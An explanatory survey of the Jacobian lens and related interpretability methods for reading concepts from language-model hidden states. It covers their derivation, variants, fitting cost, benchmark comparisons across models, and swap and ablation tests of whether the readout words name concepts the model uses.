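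*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) warns that the average can behave very differently from every matrix that went into it. In an extreme case, half of the contexts rotate a plane 90 degrees to the left and half rotate it 90 degrees to the right. Each map preserves all the information in that plane, but their average is zero.

The average also gives some positions far more influence than others. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one close by. The others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Building the lens from only the top 10% to 20% of positions improved its readouts, which suggests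 that the rest contribute mostly noise.

The J-lens averages the effects on the final state and then normalises. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging the effects on the logits would give a different result, because the derivative of the normalisation step depends on the context. A J-lens word direction is therefore close, but not equal, to the average effect on the word's logit.

### Why not fit the map by regression?

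Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, argues that linear regression, a seemingly simpler way to get a transport map, measures the wrong thing. Regression fits the matrix that best predicts final-layer states from middle-layer states. Given a state that represents basketball, it predicts a final state that includes related concepts later layers usually compute in such contexts. The Jacobian measures which words the model would become more likely to output if the state represented basketball very slightly more. This change is too small to set off that further processing, so the result stays closer to what the state already contains.

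Yan and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to contradict this. Let $f$ be the function that maps a hidden state to the average of the present and later final states. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then under mild conditions on $f$

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

and the right-hand side is the regression slope. On this account, the averaged Jacobian and the regression matrix are the same thing, and any gap between them comes from hidden states that are not Gaussian.

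The theorem treats the final state as a function of one hidden state, but in a real model the final state also depends on the hidden states at other positions. Suppose a number in the final state is $y = h + 2c$, where $c$ is a number at another position that is nearly always close to $h$. Regressing $y$ on $h$ gives a slope of about 3, because a larger $h$ usually comes with a larger $c$. The derivative with respect to $h$ is 1, because it holds $c$ fixed. The slope and the derivative differ even if both $h$ and $c$ are Gaussian. The backward passes that build the J-lens compute the derivative with the other positions' states at that layer held fixed, so Nanda's distinction still holds.

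Yan and colleagues analyze two sources of error. A single matrix can't reproduce the curvature of the layers it replaces, and the average Jacobian moves further from the best linear fit as the states become less Gaussian. In the open model Qwen3-8B, both errors shrink as the layer gets closer to the output. J-lens readouts may be noisy in roughly the first third of a model because these errors are larger there, or because those layers contain little that the model could put into words.

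### Variants and cost

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that several changes to the J-lens recipe all gave fairly similar results on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The formula targets the final layer's states, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 targets the states one layer earlier. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts, perhaps because that layer specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities. The lens also recovered intermediate concepts slightly better without it.

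Changing a hidden state can change both the information that later positions receive when they attend to it and how much they attend to it. The frozen-attention variant blocks the derivatives for how much they attend, so it counts only the change in information. This can produce word directions that affect the output more when removed from a state.

A present-only lens uses only the effect on the same position ($t' = t$), so it is the most similar to the logit lens. A future-only lens uses only the effect on later positions ($t' > t$). Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why later positions should matter. At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves facts about Michael Jordan, including basketball, but "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. It becomes likely a few tokens later, and a lens that includes effects on later positions can detect this.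 Nanda interprets Anthropic's tests as showing that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from later positions, although the developers reported that present-only readouts also looked better than the logit lens's in earlier layers.

The developers also tried taking the median instead of the mean, leaving out positions with unusually large states, and ignoring positions where the next token is punctuation. None of these changes made much difference. The amount of text also mattered little beyond a low threshold. Ten sequences were enough for the J-lens to beat both older lenses.

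The compute needed to fit a lens is proportional to the number of sequences. Each sequence requires one backward pass per coordinate of the hidden state. Qwen3.6-27B has 5,120 coordinates, so 1,000 sequences would take over five million backward passes, and ten would take 51,200. Nanda and two collaborators used 25 sequences for this model. They also fitted a lens to a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen using four sequences, which took about an hour on eight H200 GPUs.

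The notes for *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a published lens for a model with 6,144 coordinates, describe a larger fit, to 250 sequences. Running 64 coordinates at a time reduced the work to 96 backward passes per sequence, which took almost nine minutes on a machine with eight H200s. Two machines processed 125 sequences each in 18.6 hours. Since the map is an average, a weighted average of the two matrices was enough to combine the halves. Anyone can reuse the fitted lens, and reading a state with it takes one more matrix multiplication than with the logit lens.

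### Changing the backward pass: the R-lens

A backward pass multiplies derivatives layer by layer, from the output down to the layer of interest. The earlier that layer is, the more derivatives go into the product and the more their errors can accumulate. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, keep the J-lens's method but replace some of these derivatives with ones from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The model's forward computation stays the same.

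One of the R-lens's three replacement rules treats the number that normalisation divides by as a constant. Normalisation discards a state's overall size, so the ordinary derivative along the state's own direction is zero. Holding the divisor constant lets a change in that direction pass through.

Another rule applies to the activation function in the MLP. In many recent models this is SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on $z$. The R-lens uses this factor instead of the ordinary derivative. The two can have opposite signs. At $z = -2$, the factor is 0.12 and the output is −0.24, but the derivative is −0.09 because the factor itself changes with $z$.

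The last rule applies to gates, where the MLP multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the output is 12. The ordinary derivative is 4 for the first number and 3 for the second. Multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives 24, which counts the output twice. The R-lens halves both derivatives, so the total is 12, the same as the output.

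In each case, multiplying the new coefficients by the inputs gives back the actual output, which ordinary derivatives don't guarantee. That suits a lens, since it multiplies its map by a whole state. But the map no longer measures the effect of a small change, which was the original justification for the J-lens, so only experiments can show whether R-lens directions affect the model's computation. Blank and colleagues report clearer early-layer readouts in all but the smallest models they tested, which makes it less likely that early layers contain nothing readable.

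The R-lens leaves attention and all linear steps unchanged. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small networks called experts, need further adjustments. Blank and colleagues apply the rules to every expert and hold the choice of experts fixed. In some models, they also multiply the contribution of an always-active expert by a constant, which they chose by trying several values. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection of fitted lenses, uses a factor of 4 for one Qwen model and omits the expert adjustments for a larger one.

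The J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey goes a step further. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method also uses relevance propagation, but it sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and computes a separate average Jacobian for each. The final map is a weighted sum of the eight:

$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}$$

The method chooses the weights, which can be negative, so that the lens reads out known intermediate concepts. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should read out "heart". Clusters with incoherent readouts get little or negative weight. Unlike the J-lens, this map depends on examples whose intermediate concept is already known. A high score on similar examples is weaker evidence for the lens, because its weights were chosen to do well on such examples.

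### Maps to other layers and later tokens

A transport map can also end at a middle layer. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, fit linear maps from a state at one layer to the state $k$ layers later at the same position:

$$\hat h_{\ell+k} = T h_\ell + b$$

One study uses regression on hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to map an earlier layer to a later one, and tests which features of a sparse autoencoder the map can predict. If the map accurately predicts a feature's strength at the later layer, the feature was probably already present at the earlier layer and carried forward. If the prediction fails, the layers in between may have computed the feature with nonlinear steps, or attention may have brought it in from another position.

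The maps were more accurate over shorter distances. With layer 10 as the target, many features had an $R^2$ above 0.95 across one or four layers, so the map accounted for over 95% of their variation. Accuracy was generally lower with layer 20 as the target. Szablewski and Masiak also estimated that the model carries 2,198 of the state's 2,304 dimensions linearly to layer 10 from one layer earlier, 1,453 from seven layers earlier and 1,291 from ten.

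Despite the losses, the model still worked when given the predicted states. Szablewski and Masiak replaced the true states at five positions per sequence with predicted ones and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. When the prediction spanned ten layers, the damage was 7.1% of what setting those states to zero would cause. When it spanned fewer than five, the damage was under 1.2%. The results come from one small model and two target layers, but they suggest why it would be hard to carry an early state all the way to the output with any single matrix, since much of what a later layer contains did not exist in linear form at the earlier one.

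The future lens changes the target position instead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether one hidden state contains information about tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, the model writes "New" and then "York", and the state at "in" might already represent both. The researchers trained linear maps from the states of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, to the final-layer state one, two or three positions later, and converted the result to token scores with the model's unembedding matrix.

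They also tried having the model decode the hidden state, by inserting it into an unrelated prompt at the same layer and letting the model continue. The prompt was either ordinary text, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", or a sequence of ten vectors trained to bring out later tokens. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, tested only on positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly.

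| Method | Next token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 98.0% | 29.2% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| Ordinary prompt | 97.0% | 20.8% | 30.0% | 36.5% |
| Trained prompt | 97.0% | 48.4% | 43.7% | 46.9% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the linear map receives only the hidden state, while the prompts also contain the tokens between the original position and the predicted token. When the token to predict is "York", for example, the prompts already contain "New". This probably explains why the ordinary prompt improves with distance. A table that predicts each token from the one before it reached 20.1% accuracy on the second token, so the ordinary prompt got almost nothing from the hidden state there, while the trained prompt clearly got something. The trained prompt predicted later tokens most accurately from middle-layer states, but the next token most accurately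 from last-layer states. Pal and colleagues used the trained prompt for the final version of the future lens, which displays a short sequence of expected tokens for each hidden state.

The future lens treats each distance separately, so its readout shows the order in which the tokens should appear. The J-lens combines all distances in one matrix, so if "basketball" ranks high at "Jordan", the readout doesn't show whether the model is likely to write the word four or forty tokens later.

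## How well each lens recovers a known concept

The article *J-Space* (2026) tests the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" enter the top eight tokens only after layer 26, and "eight" follows at layer 29. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first at layers 22 to 24, followed by "legs" and "claws" in later layers.

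Here, the J-lens therefore shows the intermediate concept about five layers earlier and more prominently. But this is one prompt, and its author knew which word to look for. A fair comparison needs many prompts with known intermediate concepts and a fixed rule for what counts as finding one.

### Six sets of prompts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a single-token intermediate concept, and the researchers choose in advance the position where they will look for it. The table gives an example of each kind, mostly from similar sets that Blank and colleagues wrote for open models. The last column gives the J-lens's margin over the logit lens in Anthropic's test.

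| Set | Example | Intermediate concept | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars | Modest |
| Association | A passage about someone whom strangers point at and film | fame | Modest |
| Multilingual | "The opposite of 'big' is", in Spanish | small | Large |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven | Large |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog | Large |
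| Typo | "our favorite resturant" | restaurant | Large |

The measure is pass@k, the share of intermediate concepts that a lens ranks among its top k tokens at one or more layers. Suppose four prompts each have one intermediate concept, and their best ranks at any layer are 1, 10, 100 and 5,000. Then pass@1 is 25%, pass@10 is 50% and pass@100 is 75%.

Each lens's overall score is the area under its curve of pass@k against the logarithm of k, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If k runs up to 1,000, the four prompts contribute 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the lens scores 0.5. Moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

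The J-lens scored highest on all six sets, the logit lens came second and the tuned lens last. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. At the positions tested in those two sets, the next token is a period or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token will mostly list punctuation.

Pass@k scores a concept found at one layer the same as one found at thirty layers. Nanda points out that intermediate concepts probably stay in the hidden state until late layers, where the logit lens works well, so the test may understate how much the J-lens helps in earlier layers. Pass@k also ignores the rest of the readout, so "Mars" among nine meaningless fragments counts as much as "Mars" among nine words about planets. In real use, when nobody knows the concept beforehand, those two lists would be very different to work with. Nanda expects the J-lens to produce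 many false positives and would like data on how often it does.

### Fragments and premature answers

On the prompt about the fourth planet, the J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in roughly the first 58% of the model's depth. On a mental-arithmetic prompt, both lenses show "nine" and then "seven", but only the J-lens shows "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers.

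The J-lens and the logit lens differ most on two prompts with hardly any ordinary words, the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein and a face drawn with keyboard characters. The J-lens gives a coherent series of concepts for both, while the logit lens gives mostly noise at every depth. Even so, the J-lens's developers call the logit lens very useful in practice, because it shows much of the same content in the layers where it works. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues list BLOOM and Meta's OPT models as cases where the logit lens fails entirely.

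The tuned lens has the opposite problem. On the planet prompt, it gives "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward and misses "Mars". On the protein prompt, it gives the next letter of the sequence, and on the poetry prompt, it gives whitespace. "Mars" and "nine" do appear at lower ranks in some layers, below likely outputs.

According to the developers, the tuned lens can predict from early signs what kind of token the answer will be, and then lists the most likely token of that kind. It could therefore list "red" for a state that represents only that the question asks for a color.

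### Where the lenses agree

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also compares each pair of lenses layer by layer, measuring the cosine similarity between their word directions for the same token and how often their readouts share a top token.

In the first third of the model, no two lenses agree on their readouts, and none of the readouts seems meaningful. The directions of the logit lens and the tuned lens are still almost parallel, with an average cosine of about 0.9. The J-lens's directions are nearly perpendicular to both because they are squeezed into a small part of the space.

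At these depths, the tuned lens still predicts the model's output better than the logit lens does, but almost entirely because of its constant term, which is the same for every text. Someone who saw only its prediction scores might wrongly conclude that it can read early layers.

Between 38% and 58% of the way through the model's layers, the cosine similarity between the J-lens's directions and the logit lens's rises quickly from near 0 to about 0.7. The two lenses' top tokens still rarely match, because directions with a cosine of 0.7 share only about half of their squared length, and the other half can greatly change the ranking of tokens in a large vocabulary. These are the layers where the J-lens most often shows concepts that the logit lens misses.

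From about 62% to 92% of the model's depth, the readouts of the logit lens and the J-lens converge, while the tuned lens still differs because it keeps giving the model's eventual output. In the last few layers, all three agree on the next token. An auditor who reads only fairly late layers may therefore gain little from fitting a J-lens.

### Predicting the next token

The ranking reversed on the test that the tuned lens was designed for. The developers compared each lens's token probabilities with the model's own next-token prediction, and the tuned lens matched it best at every depth. The J-lens was worst, with a higher KL divergence from the model's prediction than even the logit lens through most of the network.

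The developers consider this a feature, and it is not surprising, because the lens omits the constant term and averages over effects on later positions as well as the current one.

Next-token agreement is the right test of how early a model settles on its answer, or of whether a program could stop at layer 20 and skip the remaining layers. The tuned lens is the best of the three for that. Pass@k is the better test for finding intermediate steps that don't appear in the output, although it isn't neutral. Anthropic's researchers chose concepts that differ from the output, so a lens that predicts the output perfectly is bound to do badly. The tuned lens's low score shows that it is poorly suited to finding such steps, but is little evidence of how well it was trained.

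The choice of test also explains much of a reported failure to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2. An amateur researcher fitted J-lenses to the two smallest GPT-2 models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, and checked how high each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Refitting the smaller model's lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely changed the result. Anthropic's J-lens also does worse than the logit lens on next-token agreement, so this part of the experiment doesn't contradict the original findings.

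The second part is harder to dismiss. The researcher also scored the next five tokens of the text, which should suit a lens built on later effects. In the smaller model, the J-lens was worse by 8 or 9 nats at every distance, a factor of roughly 3,000 to 8,000 in probability. The measure puts the J-lens at a disadvantage because its scores were never meant as calibrated probabilities, but a gap this large suggests that the lens may have been a poor fit for these models. The logit lens also works well on GPT-2, which leaves less for a transport map to correct. Neither part looked for a known intermediate concept, so they did not test the central claim about the J-lens.

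The same experiments show how a rank score can mislead. When the researcher kept only the largest 1% of entries in each J-lens matrix, the J-lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, the pruned lens gave only nine different top tokens, all generic filler such as commas and spaces. Filler is often the correct next token, so a lens that lists it regardless of the text can score well.

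### Results on open-weight models

Larger open models give a more favorable picture, though a mixed one. Nanda and two collaborators fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.6-27B and wrote new prompts for the six sets, since the originals were designed for a stronger model. They scored readouts by the harmonic mean of the concept's rank, which rewards a few very high ranks. (For ranks of 1 and 1,000, it is about 2.)

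They reproduced the multilingual and typo results. They also counted the association set as a success, although its scores looked poor, because their data allowed only one correct word per passage and related words ranked much higher than others. They failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, and Nanda tentatively attributes this to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. The multihop results were ambiguous. The lens seemed to work, but intervening on the answer had more effect than intervening on the intermediate concept, perhaps because the questions were too easy.

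The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* used Anthropic's six sets on a far smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Fitting the lens on 100 Wikipedia passages took about 11 hours on a laptop. The table gives the area under the pass@k curve for each set.

| Set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
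| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens scores higher on every set, but neither lens finds much on association and poetry. The scores alone can't show whether the lenses missed the concepts or the model never computed them. A model this small may not plan its rhymes. The J-lens has a large margin on multihop prompts, whereas Anthropic found a modest one in its own model.

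The tutorial also counts how often the J-lens ranks the concept higher than the logit lens does at the same layer. The J-lens does so for about 16% of the concepts in the early layers, and this share peaks at 60% at layer 17 of 24.

How much the transport step helps seems to depend on how a model's middle layers represent information. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studies models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. In one of them, the prompt asks for a description of a sport without naming it. At a middle layer, the J-lens gives the sport a probability of 0.54, while the logit lens shows punctuation fragments at about 0.001. In another looped model, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already shows the right word throughout, though weakly, and the J-lens only makes it stand out more. These examples are single readouts chosen as typical of each model,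 so they don't measure the size of the difference.

### Earlier layers and the R-lens

Blank and colleagues tested whether the R-lens, with its modified backward pass, recovers concepts earlier than the J-lens. They used five of the six kinds of prompt, leaving out arithmetic, and dropped the multihop and multilingual questions that the model couldn't answer. Their score is pass@10 averaged over layers. Unlike Anthropic's measure, it is higher when a lens recovers a concept early and at many depths.

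The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model. It did better in all the other models, both over the first half of the layers and over all layers. The margin grew with model size and was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

The R-lens recovers some concepts much earlier than the J-lens, and some that the J-lens misses. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens shows "Japan" at the token "sushi" by layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. At the misspelled word "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never shows it. At "Verona", the R-lens ranks "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens puts it below rank 1,000. The R-lens's early readouts also contain far fewer tokens unrelated to the text.

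Blank and colleagues estimated how early a lens could possibly succeed by training linear probes to tell apart ten concepts of the same kind, such as ten athletes, and noting the first layer at which the probes were at least 99% accurate. The R-lens succeeded much closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, it succeeded even earlier than the probes, so the estimate is rough.

A very early hit needs some caution because the transport map stands in for all the later layers, including any that link sushi to Japan. The map could therefore supply that link itself when the model has represented only "sushi". Readouts can't rule this out, so researchers have to intervene on the early state to learn whether "Japan" already plays a part there.

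The improvement may also depend on the task. *U-Space* (2026), which uses J-lens readouts to study when and why models are uncertain, also tried the R-lens and found no gain in early layers. Yan and colleagues tried another possible fix, building a J-lens from only the most influential text positions. According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), this version lists fewer irrelevant tokens and shows some intermediate concepts earlier.

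### When the fitting text changes the words

A fitted lens depends on both the model and the text used to fit it. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, September 2026) showed that changing this text can change the words in a readout even when the hidden state stays the same. The paper calls this effect corpus conditionality.

One experiment compared two J-lenses fitted to Qwen3.5-9B, one on 100 English passages and the other on 100 Chinese passages from the same web collection, with everything else equal. Both were applied to the same hidden states from 80 prompts, at four layers between 21 and 29. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the two lenses' top tokens were in different scripts. On factual questions, this happened in 9 cases out of 10. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens gave "London" at layer 26 and the Chinese-fitted lens gave the Chinese word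 for London.

This matters because researchers have used such readouts to argue about which language a model "thinks" in. Anthropic's paper reports English words in the middle layers for a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model's intermediate computation is in English. On one of the same paper's prompts, about antonyms, the English-fitted lens gave "large" and "big" while the Chinese-fitted lens gave their Chinese equivalents, so each lens on its own would have supported a different conclusion.

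The proposed remedy, Sparse Readout Prism, breaks each token's score into parts that different tokens can share. He and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding matrix, which involves no lens and none of the text used to fit one. It rewrites every row as

$$u_v = m + \sum_i a_{v,i}\, f_i + e_v$$

where $m$ is an offset common to all rows, each $f_i$ is a feature that many rows can share, $a_{v,i}$ is the token's weight on that feature, and $e_v$ is whatever remains. At most 256 features have a nonzero weight in any row. If $\tilde h$ is the state after transport and normalization, the token's score becomes

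$$u_v \cdot \tilde h = m \cdot \tilde h + \sum_i a_{v,i}\,(f_i \cdot \tilde h) + e_v \cdot \tilde h$$

so each feature makes a definite contribution in logits. The two words for London turn out to share their largest one. A single feature supplies 75% of the summed feature contributions under the English-fitted lens and 63% under the Chinese-fitted one.

He and colleagues counted a prompt as a match when the same feature made the largest contribution under both lenses in at least two of the four layers. By that rule, 77 of the 80 prompts matched. There were no matches in 159 comparisons with unrelated tokens, or in 240 comparisons that paired the lenses' readouts from different prompts.

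The effect also appears with other lenses and with languages that share a script. With regression-based maps related to the tuned lens, the largest feature matched on 67 of 80 prompts, and the lenses gave words in different scripts on nine out of ten translation prompts. J-lenses fitted on English and German gave different top tokens on 73 of 90 prompts but shared the largest feature on 84. Noise from small samples doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Tripling the fitting text reduced the number of prompts on which the lenses disagreed from 39 to 33 for English and Chinese, but increased it from 73 to 76 for English and German.

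The same decomposition can separate two meanings of one token. "Bug" has a single row in the unembedding matrix, so its score alone can't distinguish an insect from a software fault. In a sentence about a programmer, the advantage of "bug" over "insect" comes from features whose top tokens concern defects, crashes and debugging. In a sentence about insects, the features that contribute to the score of "bug" have top tokens such as "mosquito" and "beetle".

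The decomposition is an approximation. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen3.5-9B's unembedding matrix with the rebuilt rows, the top token stayed the same for 90% of the states they tested. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start gives different features, although they tend to group the same tokens. A feature shared by, for example, the English and Chinese words for London also doesn't show whether the model computes in English, Chinese or a representation that belongs to neither.

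In Anthropic's tests, using more than a few sequences or restricting the kind of text did little to improve the lens. This is compatible with He and colleagues' finding, because Anthropic measured whether a known concept appeared among the top tokens at any layer, while He and colleagues compared the top tokens themselves. For example, the top tokens can change from one word for London to another and still show the concept.

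The choice of fitting text may still affect Anthropic's scores on the multilingual set, where the correct answer can be an English word even though the prompt is in another language. A lens fitted on mostly English text would have an advantage there that doesn't come from the model's hidden states. Nanda suggests that English tokens may also have rows with larger norms in the unembedding matrix, which would push them toward the top of any ranked list, including the logit lens's. Refitting the J-lens on text in each prompt's own language and scoring the same prompts again would show how much of its margin on this set depends on the fitting text.

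## Whether the words name what the model computes with

A lens can rank "spider" first even if the model never uses the concept to reach its answer. The word may be left over from an earlier step, or be a side effect of a computation whose result later layers take from somewhere else. The same is true of information that a probe finds. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers change how strongly a state represents the word, run the remaining layers, and check whether the answer changes as it would if the model used the concept.

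A direction can predict a property accurately from a model's hidden states even when changing the states along it has little effect on the model's output. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trained linear probes to predict people's birth years from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component of one person's hidden state along the probe's direction with the component from a second person's state, and compared the decade the model predicted with the second person's. A probe trained by ordinary least squares fitted the birth years closely, but the replacement left the squared error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights fitted the birth years less well, but replacing the component along its direction cut the error to 7.1.

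The difference comes from how much weight a probe puts on each direction in which the states vary:

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $n$ is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a direction along which the states hardly vary can get a very large weight from a tiny, accidental covariance. The probe predicts well along that direction, but exchanging components along it barely changes the state.

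Lens directions avoid this problem because nobody fits them to labelled examples, and the J-lens takes its directions from the model's derivatives. But those derivatives are averaged over many texts, so a direction that generally makes the model output "spider" may play no part in what the model computes on a particular prompt.

### Exchanging two words in a hidden state

The main test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is the swap, which exchanges the amounts of two words in a state and leaves the rest unchanged. Let $v_s$ be the word direction of the source word, such as "spider", and $v_t$ that of the target word, such as "ant".

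1. Put the two directions side by side as the columns of a matrix, $V = [v_s \; v_t]$.
2. Compute $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two entries of $c$ are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ whose sum comes closest to $h$.
3. Exchange the two entries to get $c'$.
4. Write the difference back into the state:

$$h' = h + V(c' - c)$$

Suppose the directions are (1, 0, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1, 0) for "ant", and the state is (3, 1, 5). Swapping the coordinates $c$ = (3, 1) gives $c'$ = (1, 3). The difference is (−2, 2), so the swap adds (−2, 2, 0) to the state, making it (1, 3, 5). The third component, which could represent anything else, stays at 5.

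These directions are perpendicular, so plain inner products would have given the same amounts. Real word directions overlap. If "ant" were (0.6, 0.8, 0), a state made of three parts "spider", one part "ant" and the same 5 in the third coordinate would be (3.6, 0.8, 5). Its inner products with "spider" and "ant" are 3.6 and 2.8, because each includes some of the other word. The pseudoinverse removes the overlap and recovers 3 and 1, and swapping them gives (2.8, 2.4, 5).

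A double-strength swap adds the difference twice. In the perpendicular example this gives (−1, 5, 5), so the state has a negative amount of "spider". Anthropic's researchers usually swap at every token position and across a band of middle layers, because a copy of the old word left elsewhere could still determine the answer.

Ablation is simpler. It removes a state's component along one direction:

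$$h' = h - (\hat v \cdot h)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the word direction scaled to length 1. Ablating "spider" from (3, 1, 5) leaves (0, 1, 5). If the answer then gets worse, the model may have needed the word, but it may also have suffered from general damage. A swap is more demanding because it predicts a specific new answer, which damage would rarely produce.

### Redirecting an answer

On the prompt about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changes Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer from "8" to "6". Another prompt asks in Chinese for the antonym of "small". The J-lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changes the model's Chinese answer from "big" to "long".

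The intermediate concept can also be a plan. Two prompts each describe a history of choices between A and B, ending with A. In one prompt the last choice made the model happy, and in the other it made the model sad. The model must then answer with one letter. At the final period, the J-lens shows words such as "repeat" after the happy outcome and "switch" after the sad one. Exchanging these words between the two prompts reverses the model's choice in both.

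The researchers ran a systematic test on 50 two-hop prompts, questions that require working out one unstated fact to reach another. They replaced each intermediate concept with a random alternative of the same kind and counted a swap as successful if the answer implied by the alternative became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

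Ablation gives a matching result. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except any for the model's ten most likely output words, to avoid simply blocking the answer. The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but changed the model's predictions on ordinary text far less.

If later layers share one representation of a concept, a single swap should also change the answers to many different questions about it. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. The full test had 192 trials covering countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category. The swap succeeded in 76 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength.

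The average combines very different results across categories. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Success depended on the cosine similarity between the original state and the source word's direction, which was highest for countries and lowest for number words.

### Whether the direction already contains the answer

The spider swap may also work because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then directly add part of the new answer, and the model would not need to look up how many legs an ant has.

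To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly ("8" for "6") and varied the layers at which they applied each swap. If swapping the intermediate word (here, the animal) worked only because the swap also carried the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, among trials where the swap succeeded, the intermediate swap took effect earlier by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "8".

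Anthropic also published three outside commentaries, by Dehaene and Naccache, by Butlin and three co-authors, and by Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda's commentary, *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, raises a related objection. A model might represent a general "Frenchness", which gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries and "Paris" when combined with one for capitals. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", it could then work out "French" and "capital" in parallel and add them, without first identifying the country.

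Nanda considers this unlikely for Claude, because if it were true, swapping the country and swapping the capital would be about equally effective at any given layer, and they aren't. The objection is stronger for Qwen3.6-27B, where swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions for that model included pairs like France and Paris, whose representations are closely related.

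Arithmetic makes a cleaner test, because the same number can lead to different answers depending on where it enters the calculation. Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by way of 21 and 42. Replacing "42" with "63" makes 70 the top answer, which is 63 + 7. Replacing "21" with "63" makes it 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The direction for "63" is therefore unlikely to contain a final answer, since it led to a different one in each case. The lens also shows "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" gives 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7.

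The researchers also tested without a lens the depths at which these numbers matter. For each number in the same sum, they averaged Opus 4.5's states over prompts where that number had another value, subtracted the average for its true value, and added the difference to the model's state at one layer at a time. Changing 21 flipped the answer at around 71% of the model's depth, changing 42 at around 79%, and changing 49, the final result, only in the last few layers. The J-lens shows each number at about the depth where changing it flipped the answer.

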